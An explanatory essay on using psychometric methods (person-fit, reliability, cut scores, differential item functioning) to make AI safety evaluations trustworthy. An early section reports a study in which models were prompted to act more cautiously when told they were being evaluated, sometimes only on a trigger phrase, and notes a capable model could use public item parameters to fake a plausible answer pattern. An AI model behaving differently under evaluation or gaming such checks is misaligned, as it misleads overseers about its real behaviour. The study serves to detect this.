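Two pupils can both score 20 out of 40 with very different answers. One gets the easier half right. The other solves many of the hardest problems but fails simple ones, perhaps through carelessness or because someone leaked part of the test. *Person-fit statistics* measure how improbable a pupil's answers are, given their estimated ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used them to look for models that behave differently under evaluation. They gave models a standing instruction that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, although here the model looks safer than it normally is and its score goes up. The instruction covered every item in some runs, and in others only the model's weakest category of harm or only items with a trigger phrase.

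The researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of 171 models behaving normally. On 196 HarmBench items, person-fit then caught 28 of 31 runs in which the model was cautious in one category (90%) and 29 of 30 in which it responded to a trigger (97%). It caught only 11 of the 31 runs in which the model was cautious throughout (35%), because such a model looks much like one that is always strict.

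A second test, *ability shift*, compares a new estimate of θ from 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. It detected 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Together, the two tests detected 94–97% of each type of run. Ability shift needs an earlier estimate that was not distorted by overcaution, so it would not help with a model that had been overcautious from its first test onward.

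A test with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one model in 100 shows the behaviour. A test that correctly flags 90% of those models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag about 11 models in every 100, of which only about one would show the behaviour. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a model again, but it is far from proof of the behaviour.

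An auditor can use *response fingerprints* to check whether an online service is still running the model that evaluators tested. The auditor gives the service 500 chosen items and compares each answer with the stored answers from known models. This method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It can work even when two models have the same estimated ability. Among the 41 pairs that a 40-item ability test could not distinguish, the typical pair still disagreed on 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks.

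Auditors first have to measure how much a model's results vary when the same test is repeated. The median disagreement between repeated runs was 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer but 25% on TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can push an answer across the scoring threshold. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, although the researchers' estimate of ordinary variation for that comparison was 2.0%. A customer, or a regulator relying on the earlier test, would have had no other sign of the change.

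The sandbagging results are limited mainly because the researchers prompted models to change their behaviour rather than training them to, so the study does not show that its methods would catch a model trained to evade them. The item parameters are also public, so a capable model could in principle use them to produce a believable pattern of answers.

### Are AI models a population of test-takers?

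Testing organisations typically estimate item difficulty from thousands of people who answer independently. AI researchers have only a few hundred models, many of them closely related. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 in the safety study. Versions of one model tend to share training data and mistakes, so 36 of them provide much less evidence than 36 unrelated test-takers would. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) excluded fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of near-copies could distort the estimates.

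Small samples also make the estimates unstable. If an item divides the available models perfectly, the software keeps raising its estimated discrimination without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the stability of the estimates by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme values towards the middle raised this to 68%. The corrected estimates are usable, but they are still far from fixed properties of the items.

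Which traits appear also depends on who is tested. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, the older ones do better at almost everything, so an analysis of their marks would find one broad factor that largely tracks age. Within a single year group, reading and arithmetic might appear as separate factors. Among language models, size could have the same effect as age. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation, and size accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that such factors are largely stand-ins for size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities.

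The evidence for this proposal is mixed. Kearns's model has two factors of similar weight instead of one dominant factor, and they explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But a version without size that used a curved relationship between capability and score gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor without any correction for size. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). The thesis is still a good reason to check whether a trait reflects more than size, which the safety study did not include in its factor analysis.

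Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the models in use change quickly. The safety study, from August 2026, includes no Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so its estimates are based on models well behind those whose release now raises the hardest questions. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters describe the models under evaluation and are not intrinsic to the items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) finds only moderate agreement across languages in the difficulty of benchmark items, between 0.52 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

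Using difficulty estimates from human exams would not solve the problem. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) finds that language models do not respond to test items as people do. Researchers also disagree about what a trait is in a language model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe a continuing debate over whether psychometric tests detect meaningful patterns in a model or only sophisticated mimicry. They add that models' sensitivity to the wording of prompts makes it harder to assume that traits are stable.

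Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from their roadmap because, they argue, the correct response to a safety question depends on context and values. This is a serious objection to interpreting θ as "safety". It is a weaker objection to a narrower interpretation, such as "how readily this model refuses", because people can measure that without agreeing on how strict a model should be.

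Estimates from older models also appear to remain useful for newer ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models using only data from earlier models and a few results from each new model. The typical error fell from 9.2 points with one known result to 2.6 with ten. *RIDE* (2025) reports that adding five models to a group of 35 left the order of item difficulties almost unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because 35 of the 40 models were the same in both analyses.

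Human testing does not meet the ideal either. Examiners constantly add and retire questions, and they keep successive versions on one scale by repeating some items, called linking items. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that comparisons between versions can be valid even if these items don't behave identically every time. The items may also work differently for different groups, a problem called differential item functioning that human testers check for.

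On this evidence, a developer can reasonably trust the finding that refusal benchmarks reward strictness, and can use θ to compare models similar to those in the original study. Treating an old estimate of item difficulty as settled for a new frontier model would be risky. Developers could keep such estimates current by giving this year's questions to stored copies of last year's models, but Truong and colleagues report that they almost never do. The paper's example of what developers can miss as a result is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose estimated safety θ rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June and then fell to 0.02 in the November version.

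## How precise is a score, and where should the danger line be drawn?

A change in a model's score, like the rise and fall in GPT-3.5's estimated safety, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score would vary if the model stayed the same. Testing professionals call the consistency of scores across repeated testing *reliability*. The Standards call for higher reliability when a decision has serious consequences, as they do for evidence of validity, and also when the decision is hard to reverse.

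### True scores and standard errors

Suppose a pupil could take a reading test many times, with new passages each time and no memory of earlier attempts. The scores would vary, and test theorists call their average the pupil's *true score*. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between one score and the true score. Nobody can test a child hundreds of times, so testers estimate it from a group of pupils:

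standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 3 points, so about two-thirds of scores would fall within 3 points of the pupil's true score.

The term "true score" can mislead. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines it only as an average over repetitions, so it depends on what the tester counts as a repetition. For example, a tester might want to know whether applicants to a degree programme would rank in the same order if they answered different questions on another day. A reliability figure from a single sitting leaves out day-to-day variation, so it will probably be too high. Reliability also doesn't reveal a fault that recurs in every repetition, such as a model refusing to answer half the questions.

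AI evaluators can repeat a test as often as their budget allows, but rerunning the same questions shows only how much the model's answers vary, not how it would do on other questions. Reruns can also mislead. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied AI judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were exact copies because the service handling the requests had stored the first reply and sent it again, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

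### Twelve passes out of forty

Suppose a model passes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, a rate of 30%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points

An approximate 95% range for the model's success rate on tasks of this kind runs from 16% to 44%.

But tasks are often related. Five of them might involve the same kind of web server, and a model that fails one will probably fail the others. If the 40 tasks come in 8 families of 5, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the error variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises to about 11 points, and the range becomes 9% to 51%. The 40 tasks then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

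The effect can be larger. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, reports that standard errors can more than triple when they allow for repeated sampling of the same item. With so few families, even the wider range is doubtful. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated data with related questions. Only one, a Bayesian method that modelled the groups, produced ranges that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

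If the model passes none of the 40 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A better approach is to find the highest success rate that could plausibly produce 40 failures. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 7%, so the result is compatible with a model that succeeds about once in 14 attempts. If the model always passes or fails all the tasks in a family together, the developer has seen only eight independent failures, and the upper bound is 31%. Getting the bound down to 1% would take about 300 independent tasks with no successes. Since a low score clears a model for release, a developer that reports zero successes should also report this upper bound.

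### Items, runs, graders and conditions

These calculations cover only the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Educational testers developed *generalizability theory* to study several sources of error at once. It divides the variation in scores among its causes, and the main causes have close counterparts in AI evaluation.

| Source of error | School examination | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
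| Items | The paper could have contained other questions | The benchmark could have contained other tasks |
| Runs | The pupil is tired, or guesses luckily | The model gives a different answer each time |
| Graders | One examiner is stricter than another | One AI judge is stricter than another |
| Conditions | The room is noisy | The prompt, tools or computing budget change |

How much these errors matter depends on the decision. In a worked example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), two raters mark people on three tasks. Real differences between people have a variance of 0.25, and the errors that affect their ranking have a variance of 0.09, so the reliability of the ranking is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. When each person is instead compared with a fixed standard, the error variance rises to 0.12, because hard tasks and strict raters lower everyone's score, and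 reliability falls to 0.68. A safety threshold is a fixed standard, so a benchmark that ranks models well may still be poor at identifying which ones cross it.

The largest source of error also differs between tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges marked 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test marked with an answer key instead of judges, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the error variance. A more precise score would therefore take more questions on MMLU and more judges on AILuminate.

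Evaluators can use generalizability theory to plan how best to spend their budget. For the AILuminate answers, Messing calculated that using three judges and three prompt wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The usual standard errors, which leave out variation between judges and prompts, were 53–70% too small in Messing's safety and political examples.

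Anand shows why extra questions cannot make up for having one judge. When evaluators compare models, the error variance is:

V(model × item)/I + V(model × judge)/J + V(model × item × judge)/(I × J) + V(rerun)/(I × J × R)

Here I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and runs, and each V is a variance. The second term comes from particular judges favouring particular models. It doesn't contain I, so adding items doesn't reduce it. With one judge, reliability can't exceed V(model)/(V(model) + V(model × judge)). If those variances are 3 and 2, the limit is 0.6 even with a million items.

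On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, Anand estimated this limit at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and at 0.80 for the six current judges. Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each answer separately, raised the limit to 0.986. But in these paired comparisons, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The figures may differ for safety tests, although the same algebra applies whenever a single judge compares models.

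Developers also need to know how well graders agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. The correction is important in safety testing because most answers are safe, so graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each labelled a random 94% of answers safe, they would agree on about 89% of answers. For scores that determine deployment, Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

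The analogy with human testing is weakest on test conditions. An examiner treats a noisy room as bad luck and wants to know how the pupil would do on average, but an attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works. If a model passes 10% of tasks with each of four prompts and 50% with a fifth, its average of 18% is a poor guide to the danger. Evaluators should look for the best prompt and then run it on new tasks, because the highest of several imprecise scores is partly due to luck.

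### How testing bodies set a cut score

Precision matters most when a score leads to a decision. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie explain how schools and testing organisations decide where to draw the line, called the cut score. Policymakers first state what the cut score is for and what benefits they expect from it. Educators then write a *performance level descriptor*, a description of what pupils at each level should be able to do. A panel of 10 to 15 judges who know the subject and the pupils turns this description into a score.

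In the *Angoff method*, each judge imagines a test-taker who only just deserves to pass and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. For a test of five questions, a judge might give 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 3.0, so this judge's cut score is 3 out of 5. The organisers combine the judges' results, sometimes dropping the highest and lowest so that one extreme opinion cannot move the cut score.

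The *bookmark method* uses item response theory to order the questions by difficulty. Each judge works through them and places a bookmark where the borderline test-taker would no longer be likely to succeed. The method's developers defined "likely" as a probability of at least 67%.

With either method, judges usually make their first estimates alone. They then hear colleagues explain the highest and lowest estimates, see how real test-takers performed, and revise their own estimates. Policymakers can adjust the result, for instance because they would rather pass a doubtful candidate than fail one. The organisers record the judges' qualifications and training, their ratings in every round, and the reason for any adjustment. The work is slow, and Zieky and Perie calculate that setting cut scores for reading and mathematics in six school grades would take 312 days of judges' time.

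Zieky and Perie hold that there is no "true" cut score for even a perfect panel to discover. In the 1970s, some critics concluded that all cut scores were arbitrary and that testers should avoid them. The common reply was that a judgement need not be capricious. Cizek, whose definition appears in NCME's *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), compares standard setting to due process in law. On this view, a cut score is defensible if the people who set it followed sound rules.

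### From a capability threshold to a number

The Frontier Model Forum's typical threshold, significant help in making a weapon of mass destruction, resembles a performance level descriptor because it describes in words what a model above the threshold could do. Someone still has to decide which score on a particular test counts as "significant" help, and two companies could adopt the same wording but choose very different scores.

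A panel of virologists, weapons specialists and people who teach beginners in laboratories could make that decision openly. The panelists could imagine a model that only just meets the description and estimate how it would do on each question. Zieky and Perie want judges with no personal incentive to be strict or lenient, which would exclude staff whose product is waiting for release.

*A Checklist for Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Germuth and Schmid, 2011) also recommends that a licensing body report the standard error at the cut score, document who set the cut score and how, and review it regularly. The body should base the cut score on what the job requires and never use it to control how many people pass. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should set its danger line before it sees a new model's results, and should not raise the line because a valuable model has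 crossed it.

Developers also have to decide how to combine several tests. In schools, *compensatory* scoring lets a high mark in algebra make up for a low one in geometry, and *conjunctive* scoring requires a pass in both. Zieky and Perie point out that under conjunctive scoring the least reliable test controls the result. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only if a model crosses the line on all three of its weapons tests. If the model is truly over the line on each, and each test independently detects this 90% of the time, all three will detect it only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, at least one falsely low score would leave a dangerous model without the added safeguards.

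### Errors near the line

*Decision consistency* is the proportion of test-takers who would receive the same classification if they took the test twice. The 1999 Standards, as quoted in NCME's *Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), call for an estimate of it whenever scores sort people into categories. Consistency can be high overall but low near the cut score, where small errors can change the classification.

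Suppose a panel decides that a model is dangerous if it can pass 40% of a certain kind of task, and the developer tests it on 40 independent tasks. If the developer adds safeguards only when the model passes 16 or more, a model whose true rate is exactly 40% would go without them 44% of the time. Two tests of this model would lead to the same decision only about 51% of the time, barely more than chance. To miss fewer such models, the developer could add safeguards at 12 passes instead.

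| Model's true pass rate | Chance of safeguards if the rule is 16 passes | Chance of safeguards if the rule is 12 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 9% |
| 30% | 12% | 56% |
| 40% | 56% | 93% |
| 50% | 92% | Over 99% |

The lower rule catches far more models at the danger line, but it also adds safeguards to more than half of the models with a true rate of 30%. If the tasks came in families like those in the earlier example, the margin would have to be about 50% larger to give the same protection.

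Whether the extra safeguards are worth it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Zieky and Perie give a rule for licensing. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the passing score should be the score at which 67% of candidates are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the figure is 75%, and if it is k times as bad, the figure is k/(k + 1). A developer that considers wrongly clearing a dangerous model 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards should clear a model only when it is at least 99% sure that the model is below the danger line.

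That ratio is a value judgement, and a company is badly placed to make it alone. Unnecessary safeguards cause the company delays and lose it customers, whereas the harm from a weapon would fall mostly on other people. The required probability is also harder to estimate for AI models. Zieky and Perie obtain it by having experts judge real candidates as qualified or unqualified, ideally at least 100 of each, but no developer has 100 models that experts know could help with a catastrophe.

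### When models outgrow the test

A cut score is useful only while the test can distinguish between models on either side of it. If one model scores 97% on 200 questions and another scores 99%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Closely matched models are hard to separate even when their scores aren't near the maximum. When Anand limited the analysis to ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four sets of questions.

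Hacking tests show how quickly this can happen. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as saying that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if people think public benchmarks are inadequate, but the AI Index contains a similar criticism.

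The safety implications of a near-perfect score depend on how hard the test is. If the tasks are as hard as a serious attack, a model that passes them all has crossed the danger line, and the developer doesn't need a more precise measurement to know that it should act. If the tasks are much easier, a perfect score doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous. Slater considers current tests to be of this easier kind, saying that they cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals". Once a model does this well on an easy test, the developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is safe, and needs either harder tasks or evidence that its safeguards work.

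When a test is replaced, the old cut score doesn't automatically apply to the new test. Schools solve this with linking items, or by giving the same pupils both versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tried the equivalent for AI, comparing the seven models that had results on both the old and new versions of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a skilled person. When one model's time horizon was double another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. A developer that moved its danger line by a fixed proportion would therefore put it in the wrong place.

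Seven models are too few to estimate the relationship well. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would require testing roughly 23 to 31 models on both versions. Stored copies of older models could help reach that number, especially if their scores span the range around the danger line.

### Can experts judge a danger nobody has seen?

Critics could object that panels work for schools because teachers have met thousands of borderline pupils. Zieky and Perie say that all cut scores ultimately rest on knowledge of what people can do. For example, nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because we know they can't. No expert has seen a model just capable enough to help a novice kill thousands of people. A panel would have to guess how a hypothetical model would answer each question, and then how much a hypothetical attacker would gain from it. Even for ordinary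 pupils, Zieky and Perie want a "reality check" against actual scores and advise organisers to be ready to abandon the panel's result.

The best reply is that experts can judge the parts of the problem they have seen. People who train laboratory staff know which mistakes beginners make and which ones usually end an experiment. They can check whether a model catches those mistakes, and trials with novices, like the one with 153 participants, can test their predictions. Someone also has to draw the line, and if no panel does, managers will, perhaps without recording their reasons.

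This reply justifies using a panel, but it doesn't show that the panel's line is in the right place. Specialists with the same training may share a blind spot, and their agreement would not reveal it. Caban similarly notes that graders can agree perfectly about distorted evidence. Discussion between rounds may also hide uncertainty by drawing the estimates together. If 12 judges initially put the danger line between 25% and 60% and later settle on 40%, the developer should keep the first estimates and start adding safeguards nearer 25%.

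## What does fairness review do, and whom would it protect in AI evaluation?

A cut score treats everyone on the same side of it alike, which is reasonable only if a given score means the same thing for every test-taker. If a mathematics test has wordy questions, for example, a school may mistakenly send a pupil who is still learning English to a remedial mathematics class. *Fairness review* means finding and removing such problems, ideally before anyone acts on the scores.

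### How fairness became part of validity

Early editions of the Standards required less of test developers on fairness. The 1985 edition defined "item bias" and "predictive bias", but in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) complained that it required developers to investigate predictive bias only if they had reason to suspect it and an investigation was feasible. The 1999 edition spread the subject over three chapters. The 2014 edition merged them into one chapter of 20 standards. In *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, Cook describes this as the most extensive change to any chapter. The merged chapter calls fairness "a fundamental validity issue", a phrase that Educational Testing Service (ETS) quotes in its advice to test developers.

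In a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Michael Zieky of ETS explains that anything irrelevant that affects scores makes a test less valid, but makes it unfair only if it affects some groups more than others. If some essay markers are strict and are assigned at random, the scores are less accurate but no group is at a disadvantage. The test also becomes unfair if the strict markers mostly grade one group's essays. A gap between two groups' average scores does not by itself show that the test is unfair, because the groups may really differ in what it measures.

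### Steps in a review

Much of fairness review happens before anyone takes the test. Item writers follow guidelines that warn against three kinds of barrier. A cognitive barrier is irrelevant knowledge, such as knowing what a thresher is to solve a problem about fractions. An affective barrier is material likely to upset or anger some test-takers, and a physical barrier might be small print. Reviewers then check the items, and an advisory committee can look for problems the writers missed. Writers, reviewers and committee all allow difficult or unpleasant content if the construct requires it. For example, a passage about food contaminated with intestinal bacteria does not belong in a general reading test but may belong in a test for restaurant inspectors.

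Large testing programmes usually try out new items on real test-takers. Analysts flag items that are too easy, too hard or poor at separating stronger from weaker candidates, as Lin and Steedle describe in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*. Analysts also check for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when groups matched on ability perform differently on an item.

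Good item writing doesn't remove every barrier, so testers also change the conditions for particular people. AERA, APA and NCME distinguish an *accommodation*, which leaves the construct intact and gives comparable scores, from a *modification*, which changes the construct and may make scores incomparable. Braille is an accommodation in a history test. Reading the passages aloud might be an accommodation in a science test, but it would be a modification in a test of whether children can decode print.

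AI benchmarks have similar barriers. A harmless chemistry question may trigger a refusal because its wording resembles a request for a weapon, and a hacking task may require commands in a format that only one company trains its models to use. A panel with members from several developers could catch both problems with little effort, but its members would need to see the items, which would create a security problem.

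### The Golden Rule settlement

The best-known dispute over fairness review began in Illinois in the 1970s. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several black individuals sued ETS and the state's insurance director, alleging that the licensing exam for insurance agents discriminated against black candidates and was unrelated to the job. The parties settled in November 1984, after eight years. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) describes the terms. ETS would divide the questions into two pools. The preferred pool would contain questions that at least 40% of black candidates, 40% of white candidates and 40% of all candidates answered correctly, and on which the shares of black and white candidates answering correctly differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS would build new tests from this pool as long as the pool held enough questions, and would publish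 results by race every year.

Supporters hoped the rule would spread, and Education Week (1985) reported bills to adopt it in five states. *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* (1995), a report by the testing reform group FairTest, credits the settlement with prompting the group's creation. ETS's lawyer, Stanford von Mayrhauser, objected that inferring bias from differences in performance was "an unwarranted inferential leap".

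A made-up example shows why. Two groups of 100 people answer one question, and the examiners divide them into two bands by ability.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 10 of 20 correct (50%) | 40 of 80 correct (50%) |
| Higher band | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Everyone | 82% | 58% |

People of equal ability do equally well on this question whichever group they belong to. The 24-point gap arises because a larger share of group X is in the higher band, perhaps due to better schooling. The Golden Rule would still put the question in the less preferred pool. It could also miss a biased question if the bias offset a difference in ability.

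Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped shape the settlement for Golden Rule, offered a narrower defence. He argued that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to choose the one with the larger racial gap. Zieky's chapter in Dorans and Cook similarly recommends considering group differences when choosing among equally valid content. For example, test designers can avoid problems that depend heavily on spatial visualisation, on which women tend to do less well, if other problems serve the purpose equally well.

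Two equally hard questions may differ in how well they measure ability. Suppose groups X and Y are the same size, and everyone in X has an ability of 0.5 on the scale used in item response theory, while everyone in Y has −0.5. On a question of average difficulty that discriminates sharply between ability levels (a = 1.5), about 68% of X and 32% of Y succeed. On one that discriminates weakly (a = 0.5), the rates are 56% and 44%. Half of all candidates answer each question correctly, but the Golden Rule would lead test makers to choose the second, which has a smaller gap between the groups because it reveals less about ability. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the procedure to questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. It found the procedure ineffective at detecting biased items and warned that it could make tests less reliable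 and less valid.

Shapiro and colleagues replied that the profession's own methods had not reduced racial gaps either, and that significant evidence showed the settlement worked. All three had worked for Golden Rule, and they measured success by whether the gap shrank, which is a different goal from removing biased items. Someone could still support the rule as a way to admit more black candidates to the occupation, but they should present that as a policy argument.

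### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

The *Mantel-Haenszel method* makes the comparison that the Golden Rule leaves out. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by ability, usually by their total score, and compares the groups within each band. The results combine into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(X right × Y wrong / N) ÷ Σ(X wrong × Y right / N)

N is the number of people in a band, and Σ means adding up over all bands. A ratio of 1 means that matched members of the two groups do equally well.

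Suppose there is only one band, in which 30 of 40 people in group X pass an item and 20 of 40 in group Y do. The odds of passing are 30 to 10 in group X and 20 to 20 in group Y, so the odds ratio is 3. ETS converts this to its own scale of difficulty:

D = −2.35 × ln(3) ≈ −2.6

The minus sign means the item is harder for group Y. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the rules for sorting items into three categories.

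| Category | Rule | Use in a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | D is smaller than 1.0, ignoring the sign, or not significantly different from zero | Preferred |
| B | Everything between A and C | Allowed if category A runs short |
| C | D is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0, ignoring the sign | Only if essential and judged fair, with written reasons and a second reviewer's agreement |

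The example item goes in category B. Its D is large enough for category C, but with only 80 people, the 95% range for D runs from about −4.8 to −0.4, which excludes zero but includes −1.0. With 400 people in each group and the same pass rates, the item would be in category C.

A question can have a large D without being biased. Women taking a nursing exam may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do, but the question is fair if every nurse should know the answer. Matching can also go wrong. If a mathematics test has many algebra questions and few on geometry, people with the same total score are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so the geometry questions may show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. People therefore make the final decision, and when ETS finds a category C item after a test has been given, the reviewers must include people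 who did not work on the test.

The method also fails when every item is unfair to group Y by the same amount. Group Y's total scores then fall, so the method matches its members with weaker members of group X, and no single item stands out. ETS removes suspicious items from the matching score and repeats the analysis, but this helps only if most of the test is fair.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to AI developers in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used results from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of the five could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of those had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, too high to distinguish most models, leaving HarmBench, with an average of 67%.

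The data covered 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges had scored every answer, and the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had given each model a single trait estimate on HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues checked whether one trait was enough by predicting answers held back from the analysis. The best one-trait version had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with a separate trait for each type of request. Copyright was the most distinct type, which makes sense because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it memorised the text in training. But separating direct from contextual requests still improved predictions after the researchers removed the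 copyright items.

The researchers then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel method with three ability bands. With 398 items, some would show large differences by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no real differential item functioning (DIF) and set a threshold that even the most extreme item in a simulated set would rarely cross. They repeated the analysis with logistic regression.

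| How the models were matched | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| A score for each of three types of request | 1 | 2 |
| A score for each of seven subject areas | 2 | 5 |

The drop from 13 to 1 resembles the case of algebra and geometry. Two models can have the same overall score because one is stricter about copyright and the other about direct requests, and they will then differ on individual items in both categories. Comparing models with the same score on the relevant type of request removes most of these differences. The larger problem may therefore be that HarmBench combines different behaviours into one score, though someone who saw only the 13 flags might have concluded that it contained items unfair to one company.

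The audit also compared models available only through their developers' services with models that anyone can download. The first group averaged 0.776 and the second 0.507, but the audit flagged no items under any form of matching. A Golden Rule for AI benchmarks would probably have rejected many of these items because of the gap in average scores.

The audit can miss real differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Suppose one company trains its models to be unusually strict about copyright. Its models will have high copyright scores, and the analysis will match them with the other company's strictest models on copyright, so the difference between the companies will not appear in the item results. For this reason, Stewart and colleagues do not treat the smaller number of flags as evidence that real differences are absent.

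The small number of models adds to the uncertainty. If 16 of the 21 OpenAI models and 6 of the 11 Anthropic models passed an item, D would be about −2.3 in a single band. That is large, but not significantly different from zero, so the item would fall in category A under ETS's rules. Shared training methods could also create extra flags by making models from one company less independent than people are. And one of the two judges, GPT-4o, is an OpenAI model. If it marked OpenAI's answers more generously on every item, the audit would miss the effect because of the blind spot described above. So although the audit is good evidence against treating HarmBench as a measure of a single trait, it is weak evidence about the companies.

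### Who is owed fairness?

Fairness review in schools and workplaces protects test-takers because they can lose a university place or a job over a bad test. When an AI model is tested, most of the consequences fall on people who did not take the test.

The most familiar complaint is that a developer could lose contracts because a test happens to suit a rival, since benchmark scores influence which models customers buy. Screening items for DIF between developers' models would help. But developers have a weaker claim than pupils in one respect. The Standards ask test users to consider whether pupils had the opportunity to learn the material, since children don't choose their school's curriculum. An AI company decides how to train its model, so it can hardly object that nobody taught the model to refuse a certain kind of request.

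Users who speak languages other than English may have no test that covers them. A model that refuses dangerous or abusive requests in English may comply with them in Kiswahili, and its English score would not show this. The problem for these users is construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure, and comparing developers on English items does not address it.

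An irrelevant barrier that lowers a pupil's score harms the pupil, but one that lowers a model's score on a dangerous-capability test helps the developer by making the model look less capable than it is. Evaluators therefore have to look for such barriers on the public's behalf. In tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, the public's interest should come before the developer's, because the possible harm to the public is far greater than the developer's possible loss of sales.

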